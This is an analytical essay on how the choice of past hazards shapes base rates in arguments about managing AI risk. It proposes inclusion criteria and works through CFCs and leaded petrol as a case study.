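# Which past hazards belong in a base rate for managing dangerous technology

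## The argument from past successes, and why the choice of cases matters

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often use how well societies controlled earlier technologies that threatened large-scale harm as a guide to how well they will control AI. There is no official list of dangerous technologies, so each writer has to decide which ones to count.

One writer might argue from three cases that hard technological risks get managed. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant and spray-can gases that destroy the ozone layer. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Biologists wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, and no epidemic followed. Another writer might add leaded petrol, asbestos, tobacco and climate change, where producers kept selling for decades after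 the first credible warnings, and conclude that societies usually act too late. The two can agree on every fact about every case and still disagree about which hazards to count, and that choice largely determines their answer before they look at AI.

### Who argues from which list

In a July 2023 blog post, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued that the risks of AI were manageable because "we've done it before", as Kelly reported in *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can’t handle*. His main precedents were cars and nuclear weapons. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reports that he said countries had adopted speed limits, licensing and drunk-driving laws rather than banning cars. He also credited the nonproliferation regime, the treaties and inspections that limit which states hold nuclear weapons, with preventing the all-out war his generation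 had feared. Both precedents count as successes only by a lenient standard. Road crashes still kill more than a million people a year by the World Health Organization's count, and the absence of a nuclear war so far does not by itself establish that the regime prevented one.

This kind of confidence is older than the debate about AI. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking mainly of nuclear weapons and climate control, wrote that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". Nielsen (2024) quotes the passage in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* and agrees that people have done surprisingly well so far. He doubts that the record will hold if AI comes to outperform people at nearly all intellectual work and speeds up the arrival of new dangers. Later in the essay he cites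 past failures, calling those who deny such dangers the ideological descendants of the people who promoted asbestos and leaded petrol.

Pessimists rely heavily on the example of tobacco. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) sets quotations from pundits on AI regulation beside quotations from defenders of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, and invites the reader to guess which is which. It argues that AI companies are repeating a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry holds off regulation until long after the public needed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from the same history that regulation works badly when companies know more about a product's dangers than anyone else and don't disclose their research. It dates the first regulation of the tobacco industry to 1966, when companies had to start printing a health warning on the packet.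 Both works use tobacco to describe a mechanism, which is more modest than claiming to show how often societies fail. The mechanism could operate in AI even if most hazards get managed.

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, comes closer to a claim about frequency. He wants humankind to refrain from building strong AI, meaning machines with general intelligence, until its builders can show that it is stable and obedient. But he expects arms races and the promise of power to push people to build it sooner, and he thinks the historical track record makes it unwise to rely on restraint.

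The same past case can be used to support both optimism and pessimism about how elites will handle AI. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, asked "Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?" He suggested possible analogues, including nuclear weapons, climate change, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, CFCs, asteroids, cyberterrorism, the Spanish flu, the 2008 financial crisis and large wars. He also sketched an argument for hope, crediting its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. It holds that visible signs will probably precede human-level AI and that elites tend to take precautions when they see such signs, so they will probably take precautions here, and these will probably suffice. The evidence that elites respond to signs was the effort they had put into asteroids and climate change.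 But Muehlhauser also listed climate change as an example of elite failure, along with the financial crisis and the Iraq War. Large spending on a problem shows that elites are responding, but the response may still fail to control the harm. Muehlhauser took little comfort from the argument because elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and in *Elites and AI* he answered his own question "probably not".

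CFCs can also be counted as either a success or a failure. Popular Science's *Thomas Midgley, Jr. may have been the most environmentally disastrous person* profiles the engineer behind both leaded petrol and CFCs, and counts the ozone response as a win for humanity because people noticed the problem before it killed on a massive scale. *The Eco-Illogical Cycle and Climate Change*, an undated course reading, lists CFCs in a table with the pesticide DDT, leaded petrol and carbon dioxide as examples of a cycle in which societies react only to crisis. Readers who judge the case by its final result will agree with the magazine, while those who judge it by how societies got there may well agree with the course reading.

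### Base rates and the reference class problem

The argument from precedent uses a general method of forecasting called the outside view, which predicts how a project will turn out from how similar projects turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky contrasted it with the inside view, which starts from the details of the case at hand. For example, the planners of a tram line in Edinburgh took the inside view when they estimated its cost at £320 million, which included a reserve of £64 million for surprises, or 25% on top of the base estimate. The consultants Ove Arup and Partners Scotland reviewed the plans in October 2004.

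The consultants took past rail projects as their reference class, the set of past cases whose frequencies a forecaster applies to a new case. Half of those projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. These shares are base rates, meaning the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, the planners needed about £400 million. The trams opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. The estimate based on past projects was also too low, but it was closer than the planners' own.

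Kahneman and Tversky recommended the outside view because people who forecast from the inside tend to underestimate costs, delays and risks. For AI, the inside view means studying how the systems work and what developers and governments are doing about them. The outside view means asking how often societies have managed comparable hazards, and the answer depends on which hazards count as comparable. Edinburgh's tram line, for example, was a rail project, a tram project, a Scottish public contract and a large construction project, and each of those categories has its own record of overruns.

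Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in 1876 by asking how likely John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, is to live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen and consumptives die at different rates, and Smith belongs to both groups. Venn observed that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, proposed in 1949 that we use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

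That rule works for Smith because many consumptive men of fifty have lived and died. There have been far fewer dangerous technologies. A forecaster might want only hazards that closely resemble AI as its critics describe it: potentially catastrophic, new in kind, quick to spread and in the hands of a few producers. Nuclear weapons might qualify, and perhaps nothing else. Even a class of three would support very little, because if societies managed such hazards half the time, three successes in a row would occur one time in eight. Widening the class to every technology that ever alarmed anybody would give the forecaster hundreds of cases and a stable frequency, but most of those cases would have little to do with AI.

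The philosopher James Franklin has proposed that the ideal reference class contains every case that shares all the relevant features of the new one, where a feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it. A house valuer with thousands of sales on file can check that floor area affects the price and the owner's eye colour does not. Seven hazards are too few for such a check. If the well-managed ones had few producers and were also unusually frightening, no calculation could separate the two influences.

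Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the reference class problem. Versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability all face their own forms of it, and the versions that avoid it constrain belief too little to guide anyone's reasoning. He proposed treating probability as conditional from the start. For example, a man named Smith has one chance of reaching sixty-one given that he is an Englishman of fifty and another given that he has tuberculosis, and there is no unconditional number behind the two. Hájek conceded that a practical question remains, since Smith's insurer still has to decide which condition to act on. Similarly, a success rate for "dangerous technologies" has no definite meaning until its author states the class.

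Writers on AI disagree about which past cases belong in the reference class before they disagree about outcomes, a dispute some forecasters call "reference class tennis". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists analogies ranging from the invention of fire to first contact with aliens, and finds that nuclear models dominate, especially in proposals that address global catastrophe. Bhide (2024) thinks AI has less in common with nuclear weapons than with telephony or vaccines, which developed slowly through many people's work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also considers pace. It distinguishes the invention of AI methods from their adoption and spread, and examines whether people and institutions will have time to adapt.

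Gates has at least partly changed his mind about precedent. Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* that the long essay he published in August 2026 was more cautious in tone than his earlier writing. In the abbreviated version, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he writes that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading", because nothing earlier could spread so quickly or think and move like a human. He was thinking mainly of employment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him calling the AI era "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different" in a discussion of whether new jobs will replace the old ones. So he has not withdrawn what he said about nuclear treaties. But he also argues that existing institutions do not fit AI and that governments must build new ones, which is in tension with "We've done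 it before".

### Survivorship bias and selection on the outcome

A forecaster can choose a sensible reference class and still choose the cases in it badly. At a public debate in 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled that Socrates had opposed writing, that the Catholic church had opposed the printing press, and that people had once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The investor Marc Andreessen has made a similar argument from the myth of Prometheus and the fear of fire. The reasoning is that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies, and so are probably overestimating the dangers of AI. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects several sceptical arguments that assume earlier patterns of innovation will repeat with AI, and objects that more capable technologies may bring bigger problems.

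A more direct objection is that the argument begs the question. LeCun lists only technologies that people now regard as safe. His list omits passenger airships and the food additives that turned out to cause cancer, because in those cases the alarm was justified. The examples therefore support only a weaker premise, that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe. Applying that premise to AI requires assuming that AI will turn out to be safe, which the argument was supposed to prove. Gates grants that cars and nuclear weapons were dangerous but claims that people controlled them. His version has the same weakness if he includes only threats that people brought under control.

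Defenders of the optimistic argument can reply that the examples are evidence that trial and error works, and that it might work on AI too. Early engines often caught fire, and engineers added firewalls and suppression systems until fires became rare. This argument is better than the original because it offers a reason for the successes. But it also assumes that AI's early failures will be small enough for people to survive and learn from, which can't be established from examples of engines and trains.

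The underlying error is survivorship bias, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) defines as looking only at the cases that got through some process of elimination and overlooking the rest. The statistician Abraham Wald described it in 1943, in work on damage to military aircraft. Bullet holes in returning planes showed where a plane could be hit and still get home, but planes hit elsewhere were not available for inspection. The 2024 study tests language models for the bias by asking how much a trait matters for telling good items from bad ones when nearly equal shares of both have it. Someone who sees only the good items can easily take the trait for the cause of their success. Similarly, a reader of success stories may notice that scientists raised the alarm early in each one and credit the early alarm, without knowing that warnings also came early for asbestos,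 which was a failure.

Survivorship bias is one form of selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they ended. Some algebra gives the size of the distortion. Suppose that societies control a share *p* of dangerous technologies, that a controlled hazard has probability *a* of reaching a writer's list, and that an uncontrolled one has probability *b*. The share of successes on the list will then be close to

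*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the true success rate, *p*, is one half. A writer who recalls 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures will report a success rate of 75%, and a writer with those rates reversed will report 25% from the same history. Adding cases does not help if the recall rates stay the same, because the odds of success on the list equal the true odds times *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of successes recalled and *b* is the share of failures recalled.

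Selection bias affects pessimists' examples as much as optimists'. Disasters lead to lawsuits, public inquiries and history books. A chemical that a firm drops after bad laboratory results leaves almost no record, and a danger that regulators prevent early enough may later look like a false alarm. Asbestos, tobacco and leaded petrol are famous largely because they went so badly. They prove that societies can fail for decades, with enormous harm, but we can't tell from them how many other hazards people stopped in time.

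For extinction risks, the selection of cases again favours optimism. If a technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it, so a list of past hazards can never include such a case, however large the risk was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written at length about such distortions, which he calls observation selection effects. They are weaker for disasters that leave survivors, as many nuclear wars would, and philosophers disagree about how much to discount a record of survival because of them.

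Ordinary selection on the outcome can be avoided by setting the test for inclusion before looking at how any case ended. Muehlhauser partly did this in 2013 when he asked for events that resembled AI risk in important ways, whatever their result. He did not specify what counted as resemblance, and a list that runs from asteroids to a financial crisis is hard for others to extend or check. A usable test needs stated levels of severity, novelty, speed and concentration among producers, and whoever applies it has to hold CFCs and tobacco to the same levels.

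## How to write the thresholds down

Researchers have scored technological hazards on common scales since at least the 1980s, and a forecaster can start from those scales when writing down thresholds. None of those researchers was trying to estimate how often societies succeed at managing hazards, so the scales need some changes first.

### Scales that already exist

In *The nature of technological hazard*, Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic (1983) scored 93 hazards on 12 physical, biological and social descriptors. They thought the conventional definition of risk left out too much, and they called their fuller profile "hazardousness". The descriptors include the delay between exposure and harm, the number of deaths in a typical year, and the largest number of people a single event could credibly kill. Because of the last one, a technology that kills few people in most years can still score high.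 Most of the scales are logarithmic, which suits quantities known only to within a factor of ten at best.

The group recognised five signs of an extremely hazardous technology. It may be designed to kill living things, as pesticides are. It may stay potent for a very long time and cause disease years after exposure, as asbestos does. It may kill hundreds of people in one accident, as a jumbo jet can, or a few at a time across a wide area, as cars do. Finally, it may be capable of global damage that nobody had yet quantified, as was the case with acid rain.

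This scheme has no scale for novelty or for the number of firms that make a substance, two of the criteria that matter for a comparison with AI. One of its 12 descriptors is called "concentration", but it measures how strong a release is compared with the natural background.

The German risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn sorted risks into six classes named after figures from Greek myth, mainly to decide how governments should handle each. *A new and better way of classifying and managing risks?* summarises their advice. Damocles risks, such as a dam failure, have enormous potential damage and a low, well-known probability, so regulators can work from those two numbers. Cyclops risks call for more caution because the extent of damage is known but the probability is poorly known. Klinke and Renn recommended precaution for Pythia and Pandora risks, where both the damage and the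 probability are highly uncertain. They recommended public discussion for Cassandra risks, where the harm is likely and large but so delayed that few people feel any urgency, and for Medusa risks, which frighten the public much more than the experts.

These classes make poor inclusion criteria because they describe what people know at a given time. A hazard can start as a Pythia risk, when nobody can estimate the danger, and become a Medusa risk once experiments show it does little harm. But a forecaster can still use the classes to see how the choice of cases affects the success rate. A list with many Medusa risks will show a high rate, since little harm was coming anyway. Cassandra risks will tend to lower it, because a long delay before the harm appears makes control politically harder.

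### Severity: the harm expected and the harm that occurred

The most widely used severity threshold comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, as an influenza pandemic might, but not if it kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, as a major earthquake might. Both pairs of numbers equate one death with $1 million of damage. They deliberately left the range in between vague because they saw no need yet for a precise threshold. Baum (2009), in his review of the book, still gives their definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more. Other writers on catastrophic risk set the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people today.

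A count of past hazards needs a precise threshold. Ten million deaths is a defensible one because Bostrom and Cirkovic published the figure without reference to how well hazards had been managed, so a forecaster who borrows it can't have tuned it to get a particular success rate.

The choice of threshold can change a base rate roughly tenfold. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 85 events that had each killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Only 17 killed at least 1% and lasted less than a decade. Of these, 11 happened after 1500, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. With a threshold of 10% of humanity, the rate falls to 0.2% a year.

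For events above the 1% mark, Steinhardt found that frequency was roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of humanity killed. His two figures then fit the rule

yearly rate ≈ 2% × (1% / *r*).

Doubling the threshold for a catastrophe halves the rate. Based on the same history, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 25 years is about 40% at the lower threshold and 5% at the higher one. The estimate for the higher threshold is also based on very little data, because at a rate of 0.2% a year we would expect only one event in five centuries.

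Lowering the threshold causes a different problem, because small events are presumably the most likely to be missing from the records. The recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt attributes much of this to reporting. Below the 1% mark, he found fewer events than the 1/*r* rule predicts, and missing records are one possible reason.

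Realised severity is the harm that occurred, whereas potential severity is the harm that people could credibly expect if nobody acted. Steinhardt used realised severity, which is the right measure for estimating how often catastrophes happen but the wrong one for choosing which technologies to count. He also looked at technological disasters but left them out because their death tolls were so much smaller. He concludes that the mere presence of technology can't push the risk far above the historical rate. But we would see no technological catastrophes in the record both if technologies were never that dangerous and if some were but people controlled them in time.

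A threshold on actual deaths would make this worse. Suppose ten technologies would each have killed 50 million people if nobody had acted. Societies control six early, and those kill 100,000 people each. The other four kill 50 million each. The true success rate is 60%, but a forecaster who counts only hazards that killed at least 10 million people will find four cases, all failures, and report a success rate of zero.

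In general, if a hazard has potential severity *P* and control prevents a share *c* of the harm, then its realised severity is *P*(1 − *c*). A threshold *T* on realised deaths excludes every hazard for which

*c* > 1 − *T*/*P*.

With *P* at 50 million and *T* at 10 million, the list excludes every hazard for which people prevented more than 80% of the harm. The threshold selects on the outcome, even though it seems neutral, so the forecaster has to apply it to potential severity rather than actual harm.

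That means estimating something that never happened, and the estimate depends on what "nobody acted" means. Without any regulation, some firms would still have dropped a dangerous product, and some customers would have stopped buying it. The simplest convention is to assume that production follows its earlier trend and that nobody restricts or abandons the product because of the danger. It probably overstates the harm, since some people would have reacted, but it treats every hazard alike.

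The period matters as much as the convention. A material that kills 200,000 people a year causes 2 million deaths in a decade and 20 million in a century, so it meets a threshold of 10 million only over a century. A decade would exclude nearly every slow poison. Counting deaths over a century from the first credible warning treats slow and sudden hazards equally, but it also makes the estimate less certain.

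Expert estimates also change over time. Early warnings often concern a few sick workers, and the full scale becomes clear decades later. Other warnings start with talk of epidemics and shrink as the evidence improves. A workable rule is to take the highest estimate that had serious expert support before control, and to record separately whether later evidence confirmed the hazard. Bostrom and Cirkovic show why both entries are necessary with the example of a cave that might contain a lion. You may be right to stay out even if the cave turns out to be empty, but staying out of an empty cave isn't evidence that you can handle lions.

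### Onset speed and response lag

Onset speed is the time from wide use of a technology to visible large-scale harm. Hohenemser and colleagues scored a narrower delay, the time from exposure to injury. A drug might injure each patient within a day and still take years to injure enough patients for anybody to notice the pattern.

Ten years is a reasonable upper limit for "fast" onset, since a major law or treaty can easily take that long to negotiate and enforce. Anything over thirty years is "slow", because most of the officials who first allowed the technology will have retired before its harm is visible.

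Forecasters may use onset speed to decide whether a hazard enters the count, but not response lag, the time from the first credible warning to effective control. Suppose two hazards each take thirty years to cause visible harm, and governments control one five years after the first warning and the other after forty. A forecaster who selects "slow problems" by onset speed keeps both, but one who selects them by how long the whole episode lasted keeps only the failure. Writers can easily confuse the two criteria because "slow" can describe either the hazard or the response.

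Even onset speed isn't completely independent of the outcome. If governments ban a substance early, its harm may never become visible, and the forecaster then has to estimate when it would have. Harm also becomes visible sooner where somebody is measuring it.

### Novelty at the first credible warning

People get used to dangers, so a hazard that was once baffling can look ordinary to a historian. The forecaster should therefore judge how novel a hazard was at the time of the first credible warning. A credible warning here is a dated document in which someone with relevant expertise gives evidence of large-scale harm or describes a mechanism that could cause it. A general complaint that a new machine is unnatural doesn't qualify.

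X-rays show why the date matters. Doctors reported X-ray burns in 1896, within months of the discovery's announcement, when the danger was new in kind. By the time physicians warned about shops' shoe-fitting X-ray machines in the late 1940s, the danger was half a century old.

The judgement is less subjective if scorers check whether anybody had already documented the same kind of harm from a similar cause, and whether an existing law or agency plainly covered it. A hazard is "familiar" if both answers are yes, "partly new" if only one is, and "new in kind" if neither is. A class meant to resemble AI as its critics describe it would include only hazards that are "new in kind". Scorers will still disagree about what counts as similar. For example, lung disease from a new dust will seem more familiar to someone who thinks in terms of dust than to someone who thinks in terms of cancer.

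### How few producers there are

The simplest measure of producer concentration is the number of firms, but that treats a giant and a workshop as equals. Economists often use the combined market share of the largest four firms instead. They also use the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

With shares in percentage points, *H* ranges from near zero for a market of very many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The three measures can give conflicting results, as these invented markets show.

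| Market | Number of firms | Share of largest four | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms with 25% each | 4 | 100% | 2,500 |
| One firm with 85%, three with 5% each | 4 | 100% | 7,300 |
| Two firms with 40% each, eight with 2.5% each | 10 | 85% | 3,250 |

The market with ten firms is the least concentrated of the three by firm count, but the Herfindahl index ranks it as more concentrated than the market with four equal firms. The index's ranking seems right, because a regulator could reach 80% of production in the ten-firm market by dealing with two companies.

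The 2023 United States merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 points, and this threshold can serve here too. Historical records rarely give every firm's share. Where they cover only the four largest firms, a combined share of 85% is enough to pass the threshold, because the squares of the four shares add up to about 1,806 even if the firms are equal in size.

Deciding whom to count is harder. Suppose three firms make a refrigerant, five hundred manufacturers put it in their appliances, and two hundred million households own those appliances. Production is concentrated, but use is diffuse. Or suppose thirty countries each have a single national producer of equal size. Each national market scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, while the world market scores 333. A writer can usually make AI resemble a past hazard, or differ from it, by choosing the level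 at which to count.

The best level for measuring concentration is the one where stopping the fewest actors would stop the harm. For most manufactured hazards, those actors are the makers. Where governments own or direct production, each state counts as one producer. The shares should be worldwide figures from the time of the first credible warning, because regulation can drive small firms out of a market and make it look concentrated afterwards.

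### Which non-disasters to count

A hazard that caused no catastrophe may have been managed successfully, or it may never have been capable of causing one. Political scientists face the same difficulty when they study revolutions. Neither the United States in 1900 nor Canada in 1890 had a social revolution, but hardly anyone thinks these cases help much in explaining why revolutions happen. The difficulty goes back to a puzzle in logic. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to support the claim, even though ornithologists don't study shoes to learn about ravens.

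In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) proposed that researchers should choose as negative cases only those in which the outcome of interest was possible. They gave two rules for deciding this. A case is relevant if at least one of the suspected causes was present. It is irrelevant if it has a feature known to rule out the outcome, even if a suspected cause was present.

For technology, the outcome of interest is large-scale harm. A toxic substance that millions of people breathe in is relevant even if nobody has died yet, because it could cause large-scale harm. The old fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe is irrelevant, because the harm was physiologically impossible. Counting such false alarms as successes can greatly inflate a success rate. If societies controlled five of ten real hazards, the rate is 50%, but adding ten false alarms raises it to 75%.

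The principle works best when an outcome is either possible or impossible, but many hazards are merely improbable. It also conflicts with the approach of Bostrom and Cirkovic, who deliberately include dangers that are almost certainly physically impossible, such as a global disaster from a particle collider. They have good reason to, since anyone deciding whether to run a collider has to act on what is known at the time. But a forecaster counting past successes already knows the outcome. The fairest treatment is to keep a doubtful case on the list, marked "unconfirmed", and calculate the success rate with and without it. If later evidence has ruled out the harm entirely, the case belongs only in the count that includes false alarms.

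### Three measures of success

People who disagree about whether a hazard was "managed" often have different outcomes in mind. The first two of the three measures below require effective control, which means control that works in practice and holds the remaining expected harm to a tenth or less of what it would otherwise be. The third requires no control.

*Timely control* means that effective control was in force before most of the expected harm occurred. Control was timely if *H*/*P* is below one half, where *H* is the harm up to the date effective control came into force, including deaths that past exposure had already made unavoidable, and *P* is the potential severity.

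*Eventual control* means that people brought the hazard under effective control at some point, whatever harm it had done by then. Every case of timely control also counts as eventual control.

*No catastrophe so far* means that the hazard has not yet caused a civilisation-scale disaster, defined here as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity. This is the weakest measure. A product that killed 100 million people over a century would pass. A hazard that nobody controls might also pass, because a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe leaves about an even chance of seventy years without one.

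The estimate of a hazard's potential severity affects both whether it enters the list and whether its control counts as timely. Suppose a hazard killed 8 million people before it was controlled. If it would otherwise have killed 40 million, a fifth of the harm had occurred and control was timely. If it would have killed 12 million, two thirds had occurred and control was late. Both estimates pass the threshold of 10 million, so the hazard enters the list either way, but a generous estimate can turn a failure into a success.

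### The case record

The scales and cut-offs fit in one table.

| Criterion | Levels | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Potential severity, in deaths over a century | low: under 10,000; serious: 10,000 to 10 million; global: 10 million to a tenth of humanity; extreme: a tenth of humanity or more | global |
| Novelty at the first credible warning | familiar; partly new; new in kind | new in kind |
| Onset speed | fast: up to 10 years; medium: 10 to 30 years; slow: over 30 years | fast |
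| Producer concentration, by Herfindahl index | low: under 1,000; medium: 1,000 to 1,800; high: over 1,800 | high |

Realised severity uses the same levels as potential severity but has no cut-off, because it isn't used to decide which hazards to include. For damage other than deaths, each million dollars counts as one death, the rate implied by Bostrom and Cirkovic's figures.

Making potential severity compulsory and the other three tests optional is more useful than requiring a hazard to pass all four, which would leave very few cases. This approach gives eight possible reference classes, from the broadest to the narrowest. Other combinations are possible, and the research group AI Impacts used six criteria for its own list.

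Each case then ends with the same line of values:

**Case record.** Potential severity: …; realised severity: …; novelty: …; onset speed: …; producer concentration: …; hazard confirmed: …; timely control: …; eventual control: …; no catastrophe so far: …

The entry for "hazard confirmed" is yes, no or unconfirmed. The entry for each outcome measure is yes, no or "too early to say", so that an unfinished case is not counted as a success or a failure. Where expert judgments span two levels, the record includes both.

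## CFCs and leaded petrol: few producers, different outcomes

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), developed both leaded petrol and CFCs. In December 1921 he found that a little tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, in which part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment and strains the engine. Around 1928 he led a search for a nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerant and settled on a CFC that was sold as Freon. DuPont made both products in their early years, and GM owned about half of the company that sold each one.

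A regulator who wanted to stop either CFCs or leaded petrol would have had few companies to deal with. Yet industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production 22 years after the first credible warning, while the United States took about 70 years to get lead out of petrol for cars. The last country did so in 2021, 96 years after the warning about lead. This gap is evidence against the view that concentrated production makes a hazard easy to control.

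### The ozone warning and the treaty

CFCs are dangerous because they are so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere reacts with them, so they circulate for decades and slowly drift up to the stratosphere. There, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

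The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it binds to something else. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA, so a thinner ozone layer leads to more skin cancer and cataracts, and poorer crops.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this mechanism in June 1974. They had worked it out from laboratory data, and nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear signal for action to 1974, though it allows that people may have missed earlier clues.

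The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. Then the scientific case seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16%, but it lowered the estimate to 5 to 9% in 1982 and to 2 to 4% in 1984. Meanwhile, producers were finding new customers for CFCs in foams, air conditioning and electronics.

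In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that ozone over their station at Halley was thinning sharply every spring. Satellite data showed that the thinning extended across Antarctica. NASA gives the lowest reading for 1979 as 194 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead, and the lowest for 1985 as 124. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions that speed up ozone destruction on the clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar stratosphere.

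Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It first required industrial countries only to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 turned the cut into a full phase-out by 2000, and changes agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a Multilateral Fund to make the switch. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years.

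The 1987 treaty met the standard for effective control, which is a tenth or less of the expected harm remaining, only after it was amended. In 1996 Harry Slaper and colleagues at the Dutch public health institute estimated how skin cancer rates would change in the United States and north-western Europe. With no restrictions, rates would rise 300% by 2100. Under the 1987 text they would rise 100%, which leaves about a third of the expected harm. Under the Copenhagen amendments the increase would peak at about 10% around 2060, which meets the standard. Industrial countries had to comply with the Copenhagen rules by 1996.

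### DuPont and its substitutes

In the mid-1970s DuPont made about half of American CFCs and a quarter of the world's. Roughly twenty companies made most of the rest. DuPont's share adds 625 points to the Herfindahl index for the world market. If no other firm was more than half DuPont's size, the index was between about 900 and 1,600, or medium concentration on the scale used here. The American market was highly concentrated, since DuPont's share alone adds 2,500 points.

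DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It also looked for substitutes, but cut back that work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In September 1986 it publicly supported international limits but still resisted a full phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere, and later that month DuPont announced that it would leave the CFC business.

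The evidence only partly supports the popular explanation that DuPont had a substitute ready and wanted regulation to create a market for it. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, and the patents had long since expired. The replacements would be more expensive, and few firms had the chemistry to make them. But the timing doesn't fit very well, because nobody was making the likely replacements at scale, even though chemists had known about them for years. DuPont had stopped trying when the threat of regulation receded. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, has argued that most of the progress on alternatives came after governments committed to controls. If he is right, substitutes were available partly because of the treaty, and a forecaster shouldn't treat their availability as a fixed feature of the hazard.

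### How much harm the treaty prevented

Before the treaty, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that uncontrolled CFCs would cause more than 150 million extra skin cancers among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075, and more than 3 million deaths. The worldwide total would have been several times higher. Americans were only about a twentieth of humanity, but most people have darker skin that protects them better, so the worldwide total would probably have been less than twenty times the American one. Some of those deaths would have come more than a century after 1974. A fair estimate for the century is therefore close to the threshold of 10 million deaths and could be on either side of it.

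Later models projected greater damage. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065, and the ozone hole had spread beyond the Antarctic. Losses on that scale would also have damaged crops and marine life, which would put the case over the threshold. But the simulation, like this report's convention for potential severity, assumes that nobody would have reacted.

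The realised harm is much smaller. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected "some thousands of extra skin cancers" over the following fifty years. Slaper's 10% peak implies many more cases, but most skin cancers are curable. Deaths over a century probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

Compliance has been good, though not perfect. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to blow foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so someone was making it illegally. A second team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen back by 2019. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year was under a twentieth of peak global emissions in the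 1980s, so control remained effective throughout, but only because stations happened to be downwind. At the November 2026 meeting the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them.

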